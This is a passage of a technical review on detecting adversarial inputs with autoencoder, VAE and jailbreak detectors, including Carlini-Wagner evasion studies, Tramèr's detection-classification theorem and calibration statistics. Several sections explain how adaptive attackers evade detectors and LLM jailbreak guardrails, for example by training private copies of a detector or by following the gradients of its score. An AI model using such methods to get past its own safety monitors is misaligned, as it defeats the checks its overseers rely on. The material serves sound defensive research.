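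An isolation forest learns what trajectories look like for harmless prompts and flags unusual ones. It never trains on the trajectories of harmful prompts or jailbreaks, but harmful prompts still affect every trajectory through the ranking. Because the method uses ranks, it does not depend on the absolute size of distances, which can vary across layers and models.

In tests with ten kinds of jailbreak, MTK's average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four language models. On jailbreaks made with GCG, which adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request, MTK caught 93% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. On vision-language models, using a smaller bank of 300 harmless and 300 harmful inputs, its average AUROC over three sets of jailbreaks was 0.94 for LLaVA and 0.92 for Qwen-VL.

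Harmless prompts that contain alarming words are a common source of false alarms. For example, a shopkeeper might ask about shoplifting methods in order to prevent them. MTK flagged only 2% of such prompts while catching 95% of the jailbreaks, partly because 200 of the 800 harmless prompts in its bank were of this kind and came from the same collection as the test prompts. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added such prompts to the training data of seven other detectors, false alarms usually fell, but most of the detectors also caught fewer jailbreaks.

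The average AUROC over three jailbreaks rose from 0.84 with a bank of 200 prompts of each kind to 0.94 with 800, then fell to 0.91 with both 1,200 and 1,600. The default settings, including the bank of 800, are largely the ones that scored best on the test attacks, so the published results may slightly overstate performance on new attacks.

### What each detector needed

The table lists the data used to produce each method's main results. "None" under attack samples means the method was trained without them, but researchers may still have used attacks to choose its design.

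| Detector | Clean data for training | Clean data for the threshold | Other labelled data | Attack samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise autoencoders, clean-only version | The classifier's training images (50,000 in CIFAR-10) | No threshold set; results are AUROCs | None | None |
| Layer-wise autoencoders, supervised version | The same, plus a tenth of the clean test images | No threshold set; results are AUROCs | Images with random noise | Up to about 1,000 of each attack on CIFAR-10 |
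| Noise-aware VAE, Yousefi and Debroy | Activations from a period without attacks; number not stated | Not stated | None, but the type of noise must be known | None |
| Learning to Detect, Liang and colleagues | 320 safe inputs, plus 80 for validation | About 100 | 200 pairs of safe and harmful requests | None |
| SAEgis | 500,000 general samples and 800 clean images | 100 | None | 100 |
| MTK, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | 800 harmless prompts | 200 in some of the tests | 800 harmful requests | None |

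The small numbers for Learning to Detect and MTK depend on a target model that has already learned from a vast amount of data, including examples of what to refuse. The harmful requests they use are also much easier to obtain than attacks, because they are available in public collections and don't go out of date when someone invents a new jailbreak. For misclassified images, the clean-only version of the layer-wise autoencoders still comes closest to a detector built without attack samples, but it used a full training set and struggled with small perturbations.

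All of these detectors need access to the target model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an online interface usually cannot see. Anyone who replaces the model must also refit the detector. Learning to Detect takes about 14 seconds to retrain once the activations are available. SAEgis needs new sparse autoencoders, each trained on half a million samples.

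## Attackers who know about the detector

Most published detection rates, including those for layer-wise autoencoders and jailbreak detectors, were measured against attackers who ignored the detector. An attacker who takes the detector into account must also evade it, but this doesn't necessarily make the attack much harder. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio found that their repair network and classifier together were easier to fool than the classifier alone.

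### The detector and target model as one classifier

A service with a detector responds to each input with either a class or a refusal. If $C(x)$ is the target model's answer, $s(x)$ the detector's score and $\tau$ its threshold, the service as a whole computes

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}C(x) & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau\\ \bot & \text{if } s(x)>\tau,\end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ stands for a refusal. This combined model is a classifier with one extra class, and it makes errors of its own. It can refuse a clean input, or it can accept an input that the target model mislabels. An adaptive attacker looks for the second kind of error.

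Adding a detector to a given target model can only reduce the number of inputs that work as attacks, but an attacker needs just one. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so up to about $17^{3072}\approx 10^{3780}$ images lie within the budget. Even if the detector rejected all but one in a billion of the images that the target model mislabels, a vast number could remain.

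If the detector is a neural network, an attacker can usually find an input that fools both it and the classifier by following the gradients of the detector's score and the classifier's loss. The detector tends to make the same sort of mistakes on slightly altered inputs as the classifier it is meant to protect.

### Ten detectors from seven papers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The unaware attacker tried to fool only the classifier. The fully informed attacker knew the detector and its parameters. The partly informed attacker knew what kind of detector it was and how the defender had trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data.

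All three used versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack with the L2 norm. The study measured how often the attack succeeded and how large a change it needed on average. On an unprotected MNIST classifier, the average L2 change was 2.05. A good detector should either stop the attack or force a much larger change.

Several of the detectors use principal components, which are the directions along which the data vary most and the ones a linear autoencoder keeps. Another detector runs the classifier 30 times, switching off random units each time (dropout), and flags inputs for which the outputs vary. The table gives false-alarm rates where the study reports them.

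| Detector | Result with an unaware attacker | Result with a fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Attack always succeeds on MNIST; change grows from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines pixels | Catches 98% on MNIST | Attack always succeeds on MNIST; change grows from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines activations | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10 at 28% false alarms | Attack succeeds; change grows from 0.169 to 0.227 |
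| Use of minor principal components by the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds |
| Classifier limited to the main principal components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of activations | First stage catches 62% on MNIST at 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Misses attacks even in a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
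| Density of activations for the predicted class | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Change grows from 2.05 to 3.81 on MNIST |
| Disagreement under dropout | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeed; change grows to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | Corrects 80% of low-confidence attacks | Attack succeeds with no larger change |

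Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their designers had believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them. One reason is that the original papers had tested them on weak attacks. Metzen and colleagues' network, which examines activations, caught 99% of images from FGSM and from another simple attack. It did far worse against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, even with a false-alarm rate too high for any service to accept.

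One detector, which examines an image's minor principal components, succeeded on MNIST because of a quirk of the data. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, so the minor principal components consist mostly of those pixels. Ordinary attacks change them slightly, and the detector picks this up. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the edge alone, and CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border for the detector to rely on.

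The density detector is the most similar of the ten to anomaly detectors built on generative models, because it compares an input's activations with those of clean images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, about 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the clean images they were made from. The attack had apparently moved their activations well inside the normal region for the wrong class. A detector that flags low density cannot work in that case, whether or not the attacker knows about it.

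The partly informed attacker did almost as well as the fully informed one. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the MNIST training set and the defender the other half. Attacks prepared on the attacker's own copy of the model succeeded 98% of the time against both an unprotected classifier and the classifier with the extra "adversarial" class, with average changes of 5.1 and 5.3 respectively. Against the density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data needed no larger change than one with full knowledge.

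The dropout detector caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They traced the problem to the attack's formulation and tried another, which succeeded 98% of the time. A developer who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported that the detector was fairly robust. This is a reason to be cautious about adaptive tests run by a defence's own designers, such as those of the Gaussian-mixture VAE and EPS-AD.

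### MagNet and APE-GAN

None of those ten detectors used an autoencoder, a VAE or a GAN. Carlini and Wagner's second 2017 study covered two defences that did, MagNet and APE-GAN.

Meng and Chen's security claim depended on keeping MagNet's parameters secret and choosing at random among several autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner therefore assumed an attacker who knew the classifier completely and knew that MagNet was protecting it, but did not know MagNet's parameters. The attacker trained separate copies of MagNet and created adversarial images using those copies. The images also worked against the defender's version.

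In the APE-GAN test, the attacker had full knowledge of the system. The table shows the attacks' success rate and the average L2 change they needed, measured on 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target.

| Defence | Dataset | Attacks that succeeded | Average change without the defence | Average change with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
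| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

MagNet forced the attacker to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change is still too small to notice, since an L2 norm of 0.45 over 3,072 values corresponds to a typical change of about 2/255 per value. In the earlier noise-floor example, where the autoencoder's normal error was 1.11, a perturbation of this size would raise the score by only about 8% if the autoencoder removed all of it.

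Choosing among autoencoders at random protects the classifier only if they fail on different inputs. Autoencoders trained for the same task on the same kind of images evidently fail on many of the same inputs. Carlini and Wagner had to write the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet themselves because the published code did not include it, so the 100% result is for their own implementation. But the result on MNIST, where they used Meng and Chen's code, is almost the same.

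APE-GAN's generator takes in a possibly attacked image and should return a clean one. Unlike MagNet, it learns from examples of attacks, which were made with FGSM. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled both the generator and the classifier. On average, the repair moved the attacked images further from the originals, from a distance of 4.3 to 5.8. (These distances do not match the L2 changes reported for the same attack, so only their order is informative.) In some digits, the repair made faint lines in the attacked image more pronounced.

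### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector can use it to build a robust classifier. Robust classifiers are known to be hard to build, so we should expect detectors to fail as they did in these evaluations.

Take the combined model $f$ from above, which returns a class or a refusal, and any measure of distance $d$ that obeys the triangle inequality. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the combined model is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if it meets two conditions:

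- It labels the clean image correctly, so $f(x)=y$.
- For every altered image $x'$ with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$, it either answers $y$ or refuses.

The first condition rules out a detector that achieves perfect security by refusing everything.

Tramèr builds a new classifier $g$ that never refuses. Given an image $z$, $g$ returns $f$'s label if $f$ accepts $z$. If $f$ refuses, $g$ searches all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that $f$ accepts, and returns $f$'s label for that image. If the search finds nothing, $g$ guesses a label.

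This classifier is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ wherever $f$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$. To see why, suppose an attacker has changed $x$ into some $z$ with $d(x,z)\le\varepsilon/2$. If $f$ accepts $z$, the label is $y$, because $z$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ refuses $z$, the search must succeed, because the clean image $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but

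$$d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,z)+d(z,x')\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon ,$$

so $f$ labels that image $y$ too. Either way, $g$ returns the correct label.

The same reasoning appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect n errors can correct half as many.

The construction is far too slow to use, because searching every image within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that a deep network accepts is an intractable optimisation problem. But nobody has found a way to make a classifier robust by giving it unlimited computing time during classification, so a slow classifier more robust than any existing one would be nearly as surprising as a fast one.

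Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector refuses any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of an image that the classifier labels differently. Detection is therefore easier than robust classification, but only by a factor of two in the perturbation budget. On clean images, this detector's accuracy can drop to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

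### Checking detection claims against the record

The theorem gives a quick test of plausibility. Suppose a paper reports a detection rate $D$ and a false-alarm rate $F$ at the same threshold, and its classifier makes mistakes on a share $E$ of clean images. An image can go wrong in only those three ways, so the combined model's robust accuracy is at least

$$1-\big(F+(1-D)+E\big),$$

provided that the detection rate holds for the worst attack within the budget. By the theorem, a classifier with the same robust accuracy must exist at half the budget. We can then compare that figure with the best robust classifier anyone has actually built.

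For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their CIFAR-10 detector missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4, at a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. The classifier misclassified 5% of clean images. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, and hence that a classifier exists that is 56% accurate under attacks with an L2 budget of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of was 10% accurate under such attacks.

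The same group claimed a similar result on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8 and stay within the budget. No detector can catch that substitution, because the 8 is a clean image, so the test attack must have been much weaker than the budget allowed.

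Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that exists. The table shows nine of the claims, each for a different detector.

| Dataset | Budget of the detection claim | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
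| MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

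The first row is the detector with an extra "adversarial" class that Carlini and Wagner had already defeated, and the last row is the detector based on minor principal components. The ImageNet claim with an L2 budget of 1.0 is for feature squeezing, the method of Xu, Evans and Qi. Only one of the nine claims, the CIFAR-10 claim at 8/255, is below the record at the time.

Classifiers have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models in RobustBench, a public ranking that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best model was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack. Under PGD, a weaker attack, the same model was 78.21% accurate. It comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step after training that suppresses small variations in a network's activations.

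Two of the old claims still exceed this record. If a detector really reached 81% at 20/255, that would imply a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, but the best existing classifier reaches only about 75%, even at the smaller budget of 8/255. The claim of 80% at 26/255 exceeds the record by even more.

The test can also be applied to autoencoder detectors. Liu and colleagues combined reconstruction error with the divergence test and caught every PGD image on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, with a 10% false-alarm rate. If their classifier was about 90% accurate, that would imply 80% robust accuracy at a budget of about 13/255. Their detection rate is credible for the PGD images they tested, but it would be very surprising if it held for every attack at a budget of 0.1.

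Tramèr had to leave out detectors whose papers report only an AUROC, as many of the autoencoder, VAE and diffusion papers do. He also treated results on fixed attacks as claims about the worst attack. This is too harsh on some papers, because a paper that claims only to catch attackers unaware of the detector does not contradict the theorem.

### What the theorem implies about data

The new classifier $g$ uses the finished detector unchanged and needs no further training. So if a certain number of examples were enough to build a robust detector, the same examples would be enough to build a classifier that is robust at half the perturbation budget.

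This matters because data, more than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Tramèr points out that adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, but the robustness carries over poorly to new images. For at least one artificial problem, researchers have proved that a robust classifier needs more data than an ordinary one, however much computing power is available. The theorem extends such results to detectors, at twice the perturbation budget.

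Switching from classification to detection therefore doesn't overcome a shortage of data if the attacker is adaptive. A claim that a detector is robust after training on 300 clean images would imply something even more remarkable than the claims in the table, which were made with full training sets available. However, the count of training data has to include the data used for every part of the system, including any pretrained model that a few-shot detector starts from.

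The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not obey the triangle inequality. It also allows for detectors that withstand perturbations twice as large as today's classifiers can. Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee for each image, closely match this factor of two. One classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a detector from another group reaches 37% at 8/255.

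### The same score in detectors of AI-generated images

In 2026, two groups attacked a newer use of reconstruction error, which is to detect AI-generated images. Generators such as Stable Diffusion include an autoencoder, which tends to reconstruct the generator's own images more accurately than it reconstructs photographs. Several detectors therefore classify an image as AI-generated if its error is low. MagNet uses the same score but flags inputs whose error is high.

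Demchenko and colleagues tested three such detectors that need no training. The attacker knew that the detector relied on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but not the other details of its score. Only the generated images were altered. With a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC of all three detectors fell to 0.5 or below. The test used 300 generated images and 100 real ones, which is enough to show a drop this large.

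The attacks also worked when the detector used a different autoencoder from the attacker's. Light JPEG compression of the attacked images helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression did not. One of the three detectors has an optional second score, which measures how well a diffusion model reproduces the image's latent code. This score became more reliable as the perturbation grew, because the attack moved the image away from what the diffusion model had learned. It considerably weakened one of the two attacks but did much less against the other. Demchenko and colleagues did not test an attacker who targeted both scores.

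An attacker who wants to get past MagNet has to keep the reconstruction error low, which might be harder than raising it. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this because it attacked real images as well as generated ones. It tested three detectors and four image generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each generator. The attacker knew everything about the detector and had a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% in every case. One of the detectors, AEROBLADE, simply compares the reconstruction error with a threshold, so for its accuracy on the real photographs to fall this far, the attack must have pushed their error below the threshold.

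When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind the detector's training data, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors were putting all the attacked images into one category rather than guessing, which also gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test set. Such a detector can't tell attacked images in the two categories apart, but it may still stop some attackers. If it labels every attacked image "AI-generated", for example, a forger can't pass off an altered image as a photograph.

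Two standard defences did little. Purifying the images with a diffusion model left accuracy under attack near 50% in most settings. It also cut the three detectors' accuracy when there was no attack to between 51% and 63%, because it removed the small differences that they measure. After adversarial training, DIRE, which uses pixel errors, had an accuracy under attack of between 0% and 3.4%. LaRE², which uses errors in latent codes, reached 90% on images from one generator and between 23% and 39% on the other three.

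Jiang and colleagues explain the difference by the weakness of the signal. If $\phi(x)$ is the set of reconstruction errors that the detector examines, they compute

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}})-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2},$$

which compares the change that the attack causes with the original errors. For DIRE the average was about 0.9, so the attack changed the errors by almost as much as their original size. For LaRE² it was lower, and lowest where adversarial training had worked best. These results suggest that even a perturbation small enough to hide below the noise floor can control the score if someone designs it to.

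### Guardrails that need updating

On 9 June 2026, NIST argued that organisations should stop treating AI security as something they can finish. It recommended that they keep teams searching for new attacks, update defences regularly as those teams find them, and plan how to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

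In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prompts for language models and concludes that some adversarial prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. The guardrails Vassilev lists include detectors of adversarial prompts and anomaly detection, so the conclusion would cover jailbreak detectors.

The proof shows only that some true statements of the form "every algorithm that outputs this prompt is longer than $n$" have no proof that a checker could verify. It does not follow that a harmful prompt gets through. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite, and no prompt evades it. A practical limit would have to account for how many harmless requests the guardrail refuses, as Tramèr's theorem does by requiring correct answers on clean inputs.

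The theorem also has little bearing on image detectors when the perturbation budget is fixed. Only finitely many images lie within the budget, and certified defences can guarantee the right outcome for some inputs.

NIST's practical advice does not depend on the proof, and the record of broken detectors supports it. Carlini and Wagner's work suggests that developers need to test an anomaly detector's threshold and design against new attacks for as long as it is in use, rather than train it once on clean data and leave it in place.

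### What a detector can still cost an attacker

Randomness worked best among the detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated. They considered dropout the only one of the ten that was not completely broken, because it forced the attacker to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much. The attacker does not know which units will be switched off, so the adversarial image has to work for nearly all the possibilities, which is about as hard as fooling a classifier the attacker has never seen.

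People still cannot see the resulting L2 change of 1.1, but an autoencoder might detect it. The change is as large as the normal reconstruction error in the noise-floor example. If the autoencoder erased it, the score would rise by about 40%, compared with under 4% for an ordinary Carlini-Wagner perturbation. A random classifier and a reconstruction-based detector might therefore work better together than separately. Carlini and Wagner did not test this combination, and an attacker who knew about both defences would also try to keep the reconstruction error low.

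Keeping the parameters secret did not protect MagNet or the ten earlier detectors, because attackers could train copies. Secrecy should help more if the attacker cannot get similar training data, as with a hospital's private scans. But the attacker may need only a little similar data, since 5% of the MNIST training set was enough to defeat the density detector.

A detector can also make it risky to experiment on a live service. If an attacker has to try $k$ altered inputs and the detector independently catches each with probability $D$, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is

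$$(1-D)^k .$$

If a detector catches only 30% of adversarial inputs and each detection is independent, an attacker has a 0.08% chance of making 20 attempts without being detected. After a detection, the defender can block the account or examine the flagged inputs, which provide the examples of real attacks that developers of anomaly detectors lack. This benefit depends on someone following up the alerts, most of which may be false. It also disappears if the attacker can prepare the attack on a private copy of the detector, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet.

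Many attackers will never design their attacks to evade the detector. Those behind the phishing pages in NIST's example cropped and blurred pictures without using gradients. For such attackers, the relevant detection rates are those measured against attackers unaware of the detector, provided that the test attacks resemble the real ones.

Adversarial training, the main alternative, protects against adaptive attackers but makes the model less accurate on clean inputs. Bunzel found that 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were on average 12 percentage points less accurate on clean inputs than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. Even the most robust model was 5.9 points below the best ordinary one. MagNet lowered the accuracy of Meng and Chen's CIFAR-10 classifier by 3.8 points and required no retraining. That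 loss may be acceptable for a service whose attackers mostly don't know about the defence, but an attacker willing to train a copy of MagNet would get past it almost every time.

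## What goes wrong when clean examples are few

Meng and Chen trained MagNet on 45,000 clean photographs and set its thresholds with another 5,000. A hospital with a new scanner, or a city with a new traffic camera, may have only a few hundred clean images for both training and setting thresholds. A generative detector built on so few images can fail even without an attack. It may memorise its training images, have a poorly set threshold, or learn to accept anomalies that nobody noticed in the training data.

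### Memorising the training images

A network with enough weights can lower its training error by memorizing the training images instead of learning what they have in common. Its error on those images then keeps falling, while its error on new clean images levels off or rises.

If the developer bases the threshold on reconstruction errors on the training images, it will be too low for new images, and the detector will raise too many false alarms. Using held-out images instead gives roughly the intended false-alarm rate, but the threshold is higher, so more attacks get past it. In the earlier noise-floor example, a perturbation raised the normal reconstruction error by just under 4%. If memorisation doubles the normal error on new images, the same perturbation raises it by less than 1%.

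Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, measured how memorisation depends on the size of the training set. They generated 163,840 small images of a J-shaped block in varying colours, sizes, positions and orientations, and trained VAEs on different subsets of them. With about 82,000 training images they saw no memorisation, and a three-layer network did better on new images than a one-layer network. With 16,000, the three-layer network sometimes reconstructed an unfamiliar block as something close to a training image. The one-layer network overfitted in the classic way instead. As they weakened the KL term, which limits how much detail the code can hold, the training error fell steadily, but the error on new images reached a minimum and then rose slightly.

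The spacing of the training images mattered more than their number. Bozkurt and colleagues also cut the training set to as few as 8,000 images while narrowing the range of colours, sizes and positions, so that new images were as close to the training images as before. The three-layer network then did about equally well at every training-set size. When they instead used 82,000 training images but left out whole combinations of features, the results on the missing combinations were similar to those with 16,000 images. A few hundred pictures from one fixed camera may therefore be more useful than several thousand varied photographs.

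Rare but normal inputs suffer most, because they have few close relatives in the training data. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, measured how much the log-likelihood of an input $x_i$ depends on its own presence in the training set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$M_i=\log p(x_i\,|\,\mathcal{D})-\log p(x_i\,|\,\mathcal{D}\setminus\{x_i\}).$$

A VAE gave one MNIST digit a log-likelihood of about −97, average for its class, when the digit was in the training set. Without that digit in the training set, the log-likelihood fell to about −178, even though the VAE had tens of thousands of other digits to learn from. A likelihood-based detector that had not trained on the digit would probably flag it as an anomaly.

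The usual remedy for overfitting is to stop training early, but this only partly helps. In the same experiments, some digits already had high values of $M_i$ before any gap opened between the training error and the error on new digits. It is also hard to know when to stop. *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples* (2023) points out that an autoencoder's training loss does not indicate how well it detects anomalies.

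Experiments on real anomalies give a mixed picture of how much a small training set matters:

- Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six detectors on up to 2,976 healthy brain scans and found that adding scans brought only modest gains. They conclude that the algorithms limit performance more than the amount of data does. However, each scan provides nearly 80 slices, so even 100 scans contain thousands of training images, and brains look far more alike than photographs do.
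- *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2020) compared models trained on 10%, 50% and all of its healthy subjects. A plain autoencoder with a short code was the least predictable, and its results varied greatly with both the test data and the number of subjects.
- *Do Deep Neural Networks Contribute to Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2022) cut the training data from two water systems to between 10% and 75%. Simple statistical methods hardly changed, while neural networks did better with more data. On one of the two systems, principal component analysis, which does the same job as a linear autoencoder, beat every neural network when half the data or less was available.

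No published curve seems to show how well a plain autoencoder, VAE or GAN detects adversarial inputs as its training set shrinks. The closest result comes from *ViTGuard* (2024), which protects transformer-based image classifiers using a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, it detected all or nearly all inputs from three attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and its detection rate on the other attacks rose gradually as the share of data grew to 30%. But the autoencoder had already been trained on another image collection, and 10% of CIFAR-10 is still 5,000 photographs. The detector in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022), which is not a generative model, needed about 40% of CIFAR-100, or 20,000 photographs, to come close to its full performance. Neither result is strong evidence of how a detector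 trained on 300 images would perform.

### Setting a threshold with 100 clean inputs

Suppose a developer scores 100 held-out clean inputs and sets the threshold at the second-highest score. One of the 100 scores is above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate appears to be 1%. The developer cannot observe the true rate $F$, which is the share of all clean inputs that would score above the threshold.

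We can still work out how $F$ is likely to vary. It exceeds a given value $p$ only if at most one of the 100 calibration inputs belongs to the highest-scoring share $p$ of all clean inputs. The probability of this is

$$P(F>p)=(1-p)^{100}+100\,p\,(1-p)^{99},$$

which means that $F$ follows a Beta(2, 99) distribution. Its mean is $2/101$, or about 2%, and in 95% of cases it lies between about 0.2% and 5.5%. The chance that it exceeds the apparent 1% is 74%. For a service that receives a million clean inputs, that range is the difference between about 2,000 and 55,000 false alarms. SAEgis, which used 100 clean images to set a 2% target, has a similar uncertainty.

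The detection rate is just as uncertain. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and attacks score 2.5 standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. The same detector catches about 37% of attacks if the 100 calibration inputs happen to set a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and about 82% if they set one with a rate of 5.5%.

In general, a threshold at the $k$-th highest of $n$ calibration scores gives

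$$F\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k),\qquad \mathbb{E}[F]=\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

If the developer sets the threshold at the highest of the $n$ calibration scores ($k=1$), the false-alarm rate averages $1/(n+1)$, the lowest average that any of these scores can give. Guaranteeing an average of 1% therefore requires at least 99 calibration inputs. But this average is over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and a single set of 99 has a 37% chance of giving a rate above 1%. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than $p$, the developer needs $n$ to be large enough that $(1-p)^n\le 0.05$.

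| Target false-alarm rate | Calibration inputs needed on average | Calibration inputs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 11,000 | 10,999 | about 33,000 |

The last row shows the false-alarm rate needed for half the alerts to be real in the earlier example, where 100 inputs in a million were adversarial. A hospital with 300 clean scans that wanted 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was below 1% would need 299 of them for testing, leaving one for training.

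Setting the threshold on the training inputs avoids this split, but the calculation above no longer holds, because a memorised input scores lower than a new one. In *adVAE*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2019) argue that VAEs overfit when normal data are scarce and raise false alarms. They did not vary the size of the training set, but their results on five datasets allow a rough check. They fitted a smooth curve to the training scores and set the threshold so that 10% of normal inputs should exceed it. The false-alarm rates below follow from the detection rates and F1 scores they report.

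| Dataset | Normal examples in training | Autoencoder: false alarms | VAE: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1,200 | 15% | 12% |
| Cardio | 1,324 | 36% | 36% |
| Satellite | 4,020 | 8% | 9% |
| Optical | 4,053 | 13% | 10% |
| Pen | 5,371 | 9% | 9% |

The two smallest training sets gave the highest false-alarm rates, as we would expect if the models memorised their training examples. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

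A threshold chosen on a separate calibration set may produce a different false-alarm rate when inputs come from a new source. Frotscher and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on 92 brain scans and then applied it to three other collections of healthy scans. The share of healthy tissue that the detectors wrongly flagged varied widely between collections. It was highest overall on scans from weaker, 1.5-tesla machines, which were rare in the training data. It also rose with age for every method and was higher for men than for women. A larger calibration set from one hospital would measure that hospital's false-alarm rate more precisely, but it would not show the rate on another hospital's machines.

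### Anomalies in the training data

Few organisations can check every training example. If 1% of the available images are anomalous, a random training set of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one anomaly. At the same rate, a calibration set of 99 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If the threshold is set at the highest calibration score and an anomaly has that score, the detector will accept every input that looks less unusual than the anomaly.

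In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) trained an autoencoder on handwritten zeros, with twos making up 5% of the training set. At first the error on the zeros fell much faster because there were many more of them. After a few hundred passes through the data, the zeros had small errors and caused only small changes to the weights. The twos still had large errors, so they influenced the weights more, and their error now fell faster. The autoencoder needed more than 4,000 passes to learn the zeros properly, and by then it reproduced the twos about equally well. Stopping after 100 or 1,000 passes preserved a difference between the two digits, but the zeros were poorly reproduced.

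However, contamination does not explain all of the detector's poor performance. Beggel and colleagues also tried training sets with far fewer twos. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate and the share of normal images accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. The plain autoencoder scored 0.69 with 1% twos and 0.68 with 0.1%, which is about six images. It scored exactly the same on digits that were not in the training set.

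Memorisation is a better explanation for these scores. Beggel and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training errors, so the detector flagged about 10% of its own training images. But as training continued, it flagged more and more new images of the digit zero, and they describe the share it accepted as heading towards 0%. The new images must have had much larger errors than the training images, even though the detector had trained on almost 6,000 zeros.

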